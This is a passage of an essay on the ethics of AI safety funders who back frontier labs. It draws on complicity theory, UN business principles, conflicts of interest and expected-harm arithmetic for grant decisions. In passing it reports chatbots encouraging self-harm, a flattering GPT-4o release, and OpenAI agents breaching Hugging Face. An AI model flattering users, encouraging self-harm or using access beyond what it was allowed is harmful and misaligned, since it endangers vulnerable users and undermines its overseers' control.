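*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses two of Kutz's other examples, which are closer to funding a lab. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to think it also uses them to make land mines. In the second, Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the Defense Department funds and that is likely to end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the Defense Department's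 larger project, so she can't disown that project.

Pauer-Studer thinks this reply depends too much on psychology, because some people can deceive themselves comfortably. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works for. That is a better test for funders, who may be sincere when they say they support only the good part of a lab.

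Kutz's principle covers intentional participation, and no safety funder intends a chatbot to harm a teenager. Lawson (2013) argues for extending it to people who knowingly take part in a collective harm. The extended principle would cover more funders, because anyone who backs a frontier lab today has heard about the lawsuits, even if the courts haven't decided them.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with experience of conflict zones, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. According to Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, blame depends on four things:

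- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the helper is for having contributed, which depends partly on what the helper knew
- how much the helper's act contributed, or might have contributed
- how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose

Lepora and Goodin think a helper can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, as long as they knowingly contribute to the wrong. The contribution must be at least potentially causal. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, notes that tacitly assenting to a wrong, forgiving it or keeping company with the wrongdoer may be unsavoury but is not complicity.

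The words "might have contributed" suggest that a funder is less to blame if its money was replaceable, but may still be partly to blame.

### Applying them to a funder

An unrestricted grant makes the funder a participant on Kutz's account, because the money supports everything the lab does and the funder wants the lab to succeed. Lepora and Goodin would also consider when the grant was made. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had little reason to foresee that OpenAI would sell a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, so it bears little blame for the harm that chatbot caused. A funder making the same grant now would know far more about the harm but contribute much less to it, since the lab hardly needs the money.

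A funder who makes a ring-fenced grant can say, like Miriam, "I only fund the safety team." Whether this is convincing depends on the research. A method for detecting deception in any company's models is useful even if the lab never sells anything. Work that makes one company's chatbot follow instructions more reliably is part of building the product, even if the grant agreement calls it safety research. Lepora and Goodin would also count the lab's own money that the grant frees. If the lab would have paid for half of a $10 million project itself, a grant for the full amount frees $5 million for other things.

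Buying new shares involves the funder more deeply, because the lab gets cash and the funder gains only if the business does well. If the lab rushes out a product to win customers, an investor shares the aim of winning customers in a way that a donor to the lab's safety team does not, even if the investor doesn't want anyone to get hurt.

The two accounts differ most over shares bought from an employee or an earlier investor. The lab receives nothing from such a sale, so Lepora and Goodin would say the buyer contributes almost nothing, unless the buyer votes for something harmful. On Kutz's account, a part-owner who hopes the company will prosper could still be a participant.

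Even a shareholder who contributed nothing to a wrong may owe something for having profited from it. Goodin and Christian Barry argued in a later article that people who innocently benefit from a wrong can have duties to its victims. Anthropic's 2021 investors probably knew nothing about its downloads of pirated books, so calling them complicit would be harsh, but their shares rose in value partly because of models the company built in those years. Shareholders have since paid something back through the company's $1.5 billion settlement, which was about a thousandth of its value when it went public.

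A charity is least involved in a lab's harm when it accepts a donation from one of the lab's employees. The money leaves the lab and its staff, and the harm that helped to earn it has already happened. The charity becomes complicit only if it does something in return, such as keeping quiet about the lab's products or approving a weak safety test.

### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, consider much of this irrelevant. They see no reason for a funder to refuse if refusing would protect nobody. In their view, refusing may even be selfish. An investor who passes up a chance to turn $10 million into $1 billion for safety work, in order to avoid feeling tainted, puts their own peace of mind ahead of the people the money could have helped.

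Williams anticipated this charge, which he called "self-indulgent squeamishness", and admitted that it was unsettling. He replied that the charge begs the question, because it treats George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings, while George experiences it as a judgement that the work is wrong. Telling him that the feeling is minor does not show that the judgement is mistaken.

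Consequentialists can also explain some of the unease, since funders rarely know that their money changes nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one investor's refusal would stop a lab from getting started, and that the lab would do 1,000 more units of harm than the companies that would replace it. Investing then adds 10 units of harm on average, even though it will most likely add none. Kutz thinks that consequentialism and its main rival, Kantianism, both have trouble with complicity, but this calculation accounts for at least part of the problem.

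Lepora and Goodin may also agree with a consequentialist about what to do. They accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, but they hold that the contribution is still wrong in itself. A funder who agrees with them has a reason to compensate people the lab has hurt, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. A strict consequentialist would say those people have no special claim to the money.

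### The UN test

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer investors a more practical test. The UN's Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not law, though many large companies say that they follow them. What a business should do depends on its connection to the harm:

- **It causes the harm.** It should stop, and help to put things right.
- **It contributes to harm by someone else,** for instance by enabling or encouraging it. It should stop contributing, press the other party to change, and help to repair the damage.
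- **It is directly linked to the harm** through its operations, products or services and a business relationship, but hasn't contributed. It should press the other party to prevent or reduce the harm, but it has no duty to pay for repairs.

Contributing to a harm is hard to distinguish from being linked to it. In guidance published in 2018, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests considering how far the business encouraged the harm, whether it could have foreseen it and what it did to reduce it. Trivial contributions do not count. The UN's human rights office confirmed in 2013 that the principles apply to investors with small shareholdings. The UN wrote the principles for businesses, so they fit grants less well, and the rows on grants and donations below apply them by analogy.

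| Support | Likely connection to harm by the lab | What the funder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | Directly linked; contributing if the money helped substantially and the harm was foreseeable | Agree safeguards before paying, and help to repair any harm it contributed to |
| Ring-fenced grant | Directly linked at most, unless the funded work itself does harm | Check how the lab will use the work, and raise concerns about its products |
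| New shares | Usually directly linked; contributing if the investor pushed for a harmful release | Ask for safeguards as a condition of investing, then monitor them |
| Old shares | Directly linked | Vote, press managers, join with other shareholders, and consider selling if that fails |
| Accepting a donation | Usually none | Nothing under this test, though a charity can set its own rules on gifts |

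An investor without enough influence should try to gain more, for example by joining with others. If that fails, it should consider leaving, after weighing any harm that leaving might do. If it stays, it should be ready to accept the damage to its reputation. At Anthropic, where the founders hold just over half of the general votes, an outside shareholder could face the choice between leaving and staying quite soon.

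The test is stricter than the consequentialist's in that, under the principles, a business cannot offset a failure to respect people's rights by doing good elsewhere. Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety may be admirable, but it would not satisfy his duties to someone harmed by a product. An investor is also not excused because somebody else would have bought the shares.

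### Wei Dai and Tallinn

Wei Dai could have invested in Anthropic's first round, which by his account valued the company at $1 billion. He declined because he did not want to suggest that starting another lab was a good idea, or that he trusted its leaders to be careful enough. His view of Dario Amodei's thinking came partly from a private document about scaling up AI. He believed that Anthropic had invited people from the AI safety community to invest partly to gain their implicit endorsement.

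He also considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted cautious people to hold it to account. But as he remembered the terms, he would have invested through a separate company whose manager held all the votes, so he would have lent Anthropic his reputation without getting any formal say.

Someone replied to him online that an investor could buy the shares and say publicly that this was no endorsement. The replier thought one person's money was trivial compared with everyone else's, and warned against a "purity spiral". Another participant doubted this approach would work, arguing that early money matters more than later money, that many early employees joined because safety people seemed to approve, and that companies tend to shut critical investors out of later rounds. The participant added that an investor also becomes a target for persuasion. Nobody in the discussion offered data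 for these claims about startups, but they are plausible.

Tallinn said the signal had made him hesitate too. Around the time of the investment, he discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, and then went ahead.

Tallinn's main exchange with Wei Dai was about whether to choose as if setting a policy for everyone in one's position. He borrowed the idea from functional decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as settling what every agent who reasons the same way will do. He thought he and Wei Dai might plausibly belong to the same group of decision-makers.

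The size of the group matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten worried investors each put $12.4 million into a $124 million round. If one drops out, other investors replace nine-tenths of that money, and the lab loses $1.24 million. If all ten drop out, others replace only half, and the lab loses $62 million, or $6.2 million per investor. An investor who counts a share of the group's effect therefore takes responsibility for five times as much of the lab's funding as one who counts only the effect of a single cheque.

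Wei Dai rejected this argument even though it supported his decision. He had proposed a forerunner of the theory, but said he was too confused about how to apply it to people to rely on it. Investors differ in their appetite for risk, ethics and opinions of one another, so he suspected his choice was tied only to those of near-identical copies of himself in other possible universes. He relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

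That seems right about the theory, but funders can take the point seriously without it. Safety funders talk to each other, read the same forums and copy one another's decisions, so one investor's refusal can influence the next in the ordinary way. Ten people can also agree to refuse together.

Somebody later asked Wei Dai whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money, given how much good he could have done with it. He said he didn't, partly because he struggled to find people or projects he could trust not to make things worse. His answer challenges the policy of investing and giving away the gains, which works only if the investor can find good uses for them. Anthropic's value has since risen to about 1,500 times that early figure, though early investors have gained less because the company has issued many new shares.

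### The motive to overlook harm

Another reason Wei Dai gave for declining was that owning shares might bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could have this effect, even on someone who is neither dishonest nor greedy.

Suppose a foundation holds $5 billion of a lab's shares and a new safety law would cut their value by a tenth. The foundation would lose $500 million, more than Good Ventures spent on charity in the year to June 2024. Its staff might oppose the law because they sincerely care about the malaria or safety projects they could no longer fund. This charitable motive may be harder to notice than a selfish one because it feels like part of the job.

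Moskovitz and Tuna removed their personal financial motive when they moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. The nonprofit still has an institutional motive, because it will have more money to give away if Anthropic prospers.

Personal ties are even harder to remove. Before Karnofsky joined Anthropic, members of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how he could advise on AI policy while married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. One guessed that he might be among the ten people who stood to lose the most money if governments paused AI development. He replied that he often opened meetings by disclosing the marriage, and that his new role gave him no authority over grants. His wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. He thought selling them all would achieve little because, "equity or no", he could not claim to be impartial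 about a company his wife ran.

He was right that disclosure was the most he could offer, short of leaving the field. But listeners who have been warned still don't know how far to discount what they hear, and they may trust a frank speaker more than they should.

### The safeguards in use

Some organisations refuse money from the labs. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". As stated, the rule would still allow gifts from a lab's ordinary engineers, or from a foundation that owns lab shares. METR says it has usually been much stricter in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. It still depends on the labs for access to unreleased models.

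Practice elsewhere varies widely. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. Transformer found no published policy on gifts from lab employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer's own publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses money from frontier AI companies and, currently, from their employees.

Anthropic's scaling policy, adopted in February 2026, requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. This rules out a reviewer who owns a block of shares, but it is less clear whether it rules out a nonprofit whose largest donors are Anthropic staff. Karnofsky has pointed out that employees could become a major source of money for possible reviewers. Because of the flotation, a reviewer with an ordinary pension may also soon own a little of Anthropic through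 an index fund. A sensible rule would ignore that holding but treat donations from staff as a financial interest.

Recusal, which means keeping people with a conflict of interest out of a decision, works better than disclosure when others can decide instead. A foundation can easily recuse one programme officer whose husband works at a lab, but recusal can't remove a conflict that comes from the foundation's own endowment. A foundation with a large stake in a lab could reduce the problem by selling shares on a fixed schedule, or by letting people with no access to the endowment choose its AI grants. It would probably give up some growth or control, which few funders will want to do.

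Open Philanthropy's record on disclosure is mixed. Its write-up of the OpenAI grant was unusually frank about Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis. But a questioner later said to Karnofsky that the organisation had decided that same year to stop publishing most such disclosures, and he did not dispute this in his reply.

### Whether anyone has shown bias

All this shows that safety funders have a motive to go easy on the labs, but there is much less evidence that this motive has changed a particular decision.

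Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, makes the most direct accusation. Transformer reports her claim that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder with no stake in any lab might also turn PauseAI down if it thought street protests achieve little or put politicians off. To support her charge, Elmore would need evidence beyond the lack of funding, such as internal messages or a similar group with a weaker record that got money because it was friendlier to the labs.

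Some of the public record is evidence against the view that money has simply bought loyalty. Moskovitz has called on Anthropic and its competitors to slow down. Tallinn has listed speed limits on AI development among his grant priorities while holding Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published Elmore's accusation. But a rich investor risks little by making public statements, and a funder could support mild criticism while avoiding anything likely to hurt the share price.

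Evidence from medicine gives a reason to worry about conflicts of interest even without a proven case. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, a research network. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely to report favourable results than other studies. Those companies were paying for research on their own products, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much an endowment sways a foundation. It does show that money can bias findings even in a profession with strict rules about evidence.

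It is also hard to tell bias from honest agreement. People who thought well of Anthropic were more likely to invest in it or work there, so their favourable opinions may have come before the money. The opposite bias is also possible, since someone who turned down a fortune has a strong motive to believe that refusing was right.

One member of the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed signs of bias to look for by about 2031. They include Anthropic wealth supplying more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, groups that call for binding limits on AI growing more slowly than other groups, and METR growing more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The first would show only that the motive for bias had become more widespread. The other two could happen without any bias, since donors may sincerely oppose binding limits and METR may grow more slowly because it turns money away.

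A funder could run a better test itself by sending a random sample of grant applications to reviewers with no ties to any lab, hiding its staff's decisions from them, and publishing how often the two groups disagree. If the staff were consistently harder than the reviewers on applicants who wanted to restrain the labs, that would be fairly good evidence of bias, though the two groups might also differ in expertise. No major safety funder appears to have published such a comparison.

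## How to weigh near-term harm in a grant decision

Even a grantmaker with no ties to any lab has to decide how much weight to give near-term harm relative to catastrophic risk. Many safety funders think it should get little, because a catastrophe could hurt far more people.

### The argument from scale

About eight billion people are alive today. If a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average. Suppose the same grant helps a chatbot company grow, and ten people die as a result. The grant still saves a net 7,990 lives on average. It would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only one in 800 million.

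The gap widens if future people also count. If 100 billion more people would live in the future, a one-in-a-million reduction saves another 100,000 lives. In 2021 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong version of this view, called longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. But the argument from scale doesn't depend on longtermism, since the 8,000 counts only the eight billion people alive today.

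Funders can reach a figure like one in a million by dividing up the total risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction. If $10 billion of good safety work would halve that risk, then $10 million, a thousandth of the money, would lower it by 25 in a million, which would save 200,000 lives in expectation.

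The same arithmetic can count against a grant to a lab. If the money speeds up dangerous AI and raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. A funder who is 51% sure that a grant lowers the risk by that much, and 49% sure that it raises the risk by the same amount, should expect it to save only 160 lives. Tallinn is close to this position when he says he is unsure whether his effect is positive or negative.

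Near-term harm can also last a long time. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to the label "near term" partly because problems such as bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. If the ten deaths happened every year for 20 years, the total would be 200, more than the 160 lives the unsure funder expects to save.

### Objections to the argument

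Nobody can measure such small changes in probability. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp call this kind of calculation false precision. People can learn a coin's odds by tossing it many times, but forecasts about human-level AI are experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened. If $10 billion of safety work cut the risk by a hundredth instead of half, the $10 million would save 4,000 lives, not 200,000. A funder cannot tell from any observation available today which figure is closer.

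Safety funders can reply that a guess is unavoidable. Someone who ignores a risk because it is hard to measure is treating it as zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Governments prepare for pandemics without knowing how much each measure helps. The near-term harm that a grant adds is uncertain too, since nobody has measured a lab's harm per extra dollar. These are good reasons to take catastrophe seriously, but they don't make any particular estimate reliable. A careful funder would try a range of estimates for how much the grant changes the risk of catastrophe. If that range includes no change or an increase, near-term harm could reasonably settle the decision.

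Müller and Spielkamp also argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. A mother whose son died after a chatbot encouraged him has a complaint against the people who helped build it. Telling her that extinction is now slightly less likely doesn't answer that complaint. Giving her son's death extra weight in the sum wouldn't meet the objection either. If each near-term death counted ten times, ten deaths would count as 100, still far below 8,000.

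One reply is that people who would die in a catastrophe also have rights, and many of them are alive now. The objection also applies only to harm that a funder helps to cause. A donor who pays a university to study AI safety violates nobody's rights by leaving work on near-term harm to others. For a grant to a lab, the most plausible view is close to Lepora and Goodin's: the grant may be justified overall, but the funder may still owe something to the people it helped to hurt.

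A third objection is that a lab's handling of present harm is evidence of how it will handle greater danger. Safety funders should find this objection harder to dismiss, because it matters even to someone who cares only about catastrophe. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the field's fears may come true only in the future, so funders get little feedback on whether their strategies work. A lab's current products provide some of that feedback.

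In an invented example, a funder thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful labs ignore their own testers' warnings in one launch out of ten, and careless labs in four out of ten. If the lab ignores such a warning, the funder's estimate of the chance that it is careful falls from 50% to 20%. OpenAI provided roughly this kind of evidence when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' unease.

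The evidence isn't decisive, because a company may take more care to stop its models from helping with pathogens than to stop them from flattering users. The two kinds of safety seem to be related, but not closely. In the Future of Life Institute's latest grades, companies that did well overall mostly did well on current harms too, but Alibaba and Z.ai did a full grade better on current harms than overall.

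Present harm might also make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's effects on society and politics can worsen other threats to humanity. Müller and Spielkamp describe one possible route, in which human rights violations weaken a democracy, which then fails to co-operate against larger dangers. This is plausible, but neither work estimates how likely it is, so a funder can't yet quantify the risk.

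### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics think the argument from scale does damage just by being popular, because it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

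Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in topic but not in style. The table shows how the headlines about the threat to humanity changed people's ratings of present harms.

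| Rating of present harms | Change in earlier experiment | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. After correction for many tests, its P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and the effect disappeared in the larger June experiment. The only change in the table that was clearly more than chance was February's increase of 0.18, in the opposite direction. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But in June people still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, whatever they had read.

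The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harm. They are weak evidence about funders, because a foundation that spends a dollar on one risk can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

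Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety. To show that this money came at the expense of people harmed now, critics would have to show where it would otherwise have gone. Given Open Philanthropy's other interests, it seems more likely to have gone to malaria nets than to research on biased algorithms. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the safety side dispute that their field gets more resources.

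### Three decision rules

A funder who accepts the argument from scale can subtract a grant's near-term harm from the benefit of lower catastrophic risk, and make any grant for which the result is positive. This treats every grant consistently, but it can approve terrible things based on a guess. Suppose a lab is about to launch a chatbot for children that will lead to 500 deaths. The funder thinks that access to the lab will lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million, which is worth 800 lives, and so approves the grant. But nobody could tell whether the true figure was one in ten million or one in 20 million, and in the second case the benefit would be 400 lives and the funder should refuse.

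A funder can prevent this by setting a fixed limit on harm and refusing any lab that exceeds it, however large the promised benefit. But a limit on total harm penalizes labs for having many users, so a large lab could fail while a smaller, more careless rival passed. The funder would also have to refuse a grant that would make the larger lab's products much safer.

A limit on the harm that the grant itself adds would almost never block a grant to a rich lab, because one grant changes so little there. A limit on the lab's conduct would work better. For example, a funder could refuse any lab that hides known dangers from users or releases a product that failed the lab's own safety tests.

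Under a third rule, the funder makes the grant and also pays to reduce or repair the harm. If a grant adds harm that would cost about $400,000 to put right, the funder gives that much to crisis counselling or help for fraud victims. This suits a funder who thinks that people harmed now have a claim that greater benefits to others can't cancel. The rule fails when the harm is a death, which no payment repairs. Funders could also use it to justify any grant, and a charity that compensates a lab's victims may save the lab from paying them itself. Funding independent safety tests avoids that last problem because it adds to the pressure on the lab.

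The rules work better together than alone. A funder can use a limit on conduct to exclude the worst cases, a rough total to rank the remaining grants, and a payment for repair to deal with the harm it still expects to add.

### One $10 million grant, made three ways

A funder has $10 million and could give it to a lab as an unrestricted grant, to the same lab for a safety project, or to an independent evaluator that tests the lab's models. The numbers below are invented, and one unit means the same amount of expected harm whether it is near-term or catastrophic.

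- Nobody else would have supplied the $10 million.
- The lab spends a tenth of any money it can use freely on safety research and the rest on products and computing.
- Each $1 million of safety research averts 6 units of catastrophic harm.
- Each $1 million for products and computing adds 2 units of near-term harm, after allowing for how rivals respond.
- The lab would have paid for three-quarters of the safety project anyway, so fungibility is 75%.
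- Each $1 million for the evaluator averts 2 units of catastrophic harm and 0.4 units of near-term harm.

The ring-fenced grant pays for a $10 million project, but the lab would have spent $7.5 million on it anyway. The grant directly adds only $2.5 million of research and frees $7.5 million of the lab's own money. The lab puts $0.75 million of that into other safety research and $6.75 million into products and computing.

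| Grant | New safety or evaluation work | Extra products and computing | Change in near-term harm | Catastrophic harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, to the lab | $1 million | $9 million | +18 | 6 | −12 |
| Ring-fenced, to the lab | $3.25 million | $6.75 million | +13.5 | 19.5 | 6 |
| To the evaluator | $10 million | None | −4 | 20 | 24 |

The evaluator ranks first, but this depends on fungibility, the share of the ring-fenced project that the lab would have paid for anyway. If that share is only 25%, the ring-fenced grant's net benefit rises to 42 and it beats the evaluator. At 50%, the two tie. At 100%, the ring-fenced grant is no better than the unrestricted one, because the lab does the same things with either.

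The ranking is not very sensitive to the weight of near-term harm. If catastrophic harm counted ten times as much, the net benefits would be 42, 181.5 and 204, in the same order. If near-term harm counted for nothing, they would be 6, 19.5 and 20. Funders who disagree strongly about that weight could therefore agree on which grant is best but disagree about whether the unrestricted grant is worth making.

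Other assumptions could change the order. If the lab shut the evaluator out, and the evaluator's work therefore averted less than 0.6 units per $1 million, the ring-fenced grant would come first. The unrestricted grant would come first only if it also brought influence worth more than 36 units, and the record of OpenAI's board gives little reason to expect that. If other donors would have supplied half the money in every case, all three results would halve and the order would stay the same. In practice, a grant to a rich lab is much easier to replace than one to a small evaluator, which favours the evaluator.

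A funder can estimate fungibility by asking for the lab's safety budget and plans before mentioning a grant. Fungibility is probably high if the project is already in the plans, or if the work protects the lab's sales or protects it from lawsuits, such as stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. A ring-fenced grant to make a rich lab's products safer may therefore mostly free the lab's own money for computing, and a funder worried about near-term harm will usually do more good by spending the money outside the lab.

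The source of an evaluator's money matters too. Coefficient Giving says that money is "less fungible in policy work" because a group's funders affect its standing. It also says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding from any one source. An evaluator's funders probably affect its standing in the same way.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, investigated a breach of the AI-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving's main donors also moved a large stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, into a nonprofit. A second large funder without such a stake would make Redwood's findings easier to trust, though the donors' stake doesn't show that the findings were biased.

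### Steps for a grantmaker

1. Name the harms. List the people whom the lab's products hurt now, including bystanders, and note how good the evidence is for each harm. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance already asked applicants to identify the main ways their project could fail or do damage. A funder could ask a lab the same question about its products.

2. Estimate what the grant adds, which may be far less than the lab's total harm. Try a low and a high figure for each term in the formula for added harm. If the decision is the same either way, more precision is a waste of time.

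3. Choose the form of support. Fund the lab itself only if the work needs something outsiders can't get, such as an unreleased model. Coefficient Giving sets a higher standard for unrestricted grants than for project grants, which is a sensible default. It also usually starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and considers a larger grant once there is evidence of success.

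4. Set conditions and reporting. Ask for figures that outsiders can compare over time, such as how often a chatbot responds badly to suicidal users before and after the grant. A percentage improvement alone, like the one OpenAI published in 2025, is not enough. The agreement should also stop the lab from cutting its own safety budget in response to the grant, and let researchers publish bad results without its permission.

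5. Decide in advance what would end the support. The funder might stop if the lab releases a product against its own testers' advice, misses two reports, or fails to cut the rate of bad responses by a quarter within a year. Open Philanthropy's planned reviews of its 2017 grant to OpenAI had no such test for harm from products. Paying in instalments makes the threat believable, since a funder who has already paid everything has nothing left to withhold.

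6. Decide who must step aside. Anyone with shares, a job offer or a close relative at the lab or a rival should not estimate its harm or judge whether it has met the conditions. If the foundation itself owns the shares, outside reviewers should do both.

A small foundation could complete the first three steps in a few days. It has to complete the last three before the first payment, while the lab still has a reason to agree.

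### Shares a funder already owns

Holding shares bought years ago adds almost no harm, so the useful question is what the funder can do with them.

Holding shares in an AI lab is a reasonable hedge against rapid progress in AI, as Tallinn's policy assumes, but a bad one against near-term harm. If a foundation had $8 billion, with $5 billion of it in one lab, and a scandal over the lab's products halved the share price, the foundation would lose $2.5 billion, nearly a third of its assets, just when victims most needed help.

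Shareholders can vote with little effort while keeping their shares. Outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders if the founders stay united, but a proposal that the company publish yearly figures on how it handles users in crisis could embarrass managers even if it lost. Shareholders can also speak out, as Moskovitz has done in social media posts about Anthropic's pace, according to the *New York Times* report that Jacobine excerpts.

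Selling shares in a lab gives the funder cash and reduces its conflict of interest. Selling 1% of a $5 billion stake would raise $50 million, enough for five $10 million grants to evaluators. A fixed schedule, such as selling an eighth of the stake every three months, would stop staff from timing sales around news they hope for or fear. Pollard reports that many of Anthropic's employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so they have time to write such a schedule.

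For most safety funders, the best course is probably to sell their lab shares gradually and vote the ones they still hold. A funder that expects safety work to become much more valuable later has a reason to sell more slowly, but critics will distrust its judgement of the lab in the meantime.

### What funders' policies say

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals, which closed in January 2026, excluded AI governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks". Some of the work it invited, including research on legal liability, outside audits of AI companies and a database of AI incidents, could still help people harmed now. It counted burdens on other people against a project, but its example was the time that evaluators and collaborators spend, not injury to a product's users.

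The Coefficient Giving fund that now covers this work has made more than 570 grants, according to its *Navigating Transformative AI* page. The fund lists misuse and accidents among the risks of AI, but its stated aim is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe and help society prepare for major advances. The page gives no criterion for near-term harm.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, gives near-term harm more consideration. In 2024 it added a fairness track and a freedom track to its main grant round, each with its own reviewers. Its *S-Process Tracks* page warns that AI may let people with advantages "shift AI's negative externalities onto the already-disadvantaged". The page describes fairness and freedom as worth supporting for their own sake and as a stepping-stone to reducing future risks to humanity. Reviewers in all three tracks can consider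 every eligible application, so a project on present harm doesn't need the support of reviewers who care mainly about extinction.

Humanity AI, a joint initiative of ten philanthropies, starts from present harms. Its *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million for American projects on education, work and the arts in which the people most affected set the goals. Humanity AI (2026) said in a press release that it would also support efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". When a project depends on AI models, Humanity AI prioritizes open ones over closed ones such as Claude and ChatGPT.

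That preference keeps some money away from the favoured labs, but it doesn't guarantee less harm. Britain's cyber security agency partly blamed cheap open models for the rise in attacks in autumn 2026. A school that builds its own tutor on an open model also has to supply safeguards that a lab might have provided. Neither Humanity AI nor the two safety funders explain in these documents how they would weigh the harm one of their own grants might add.
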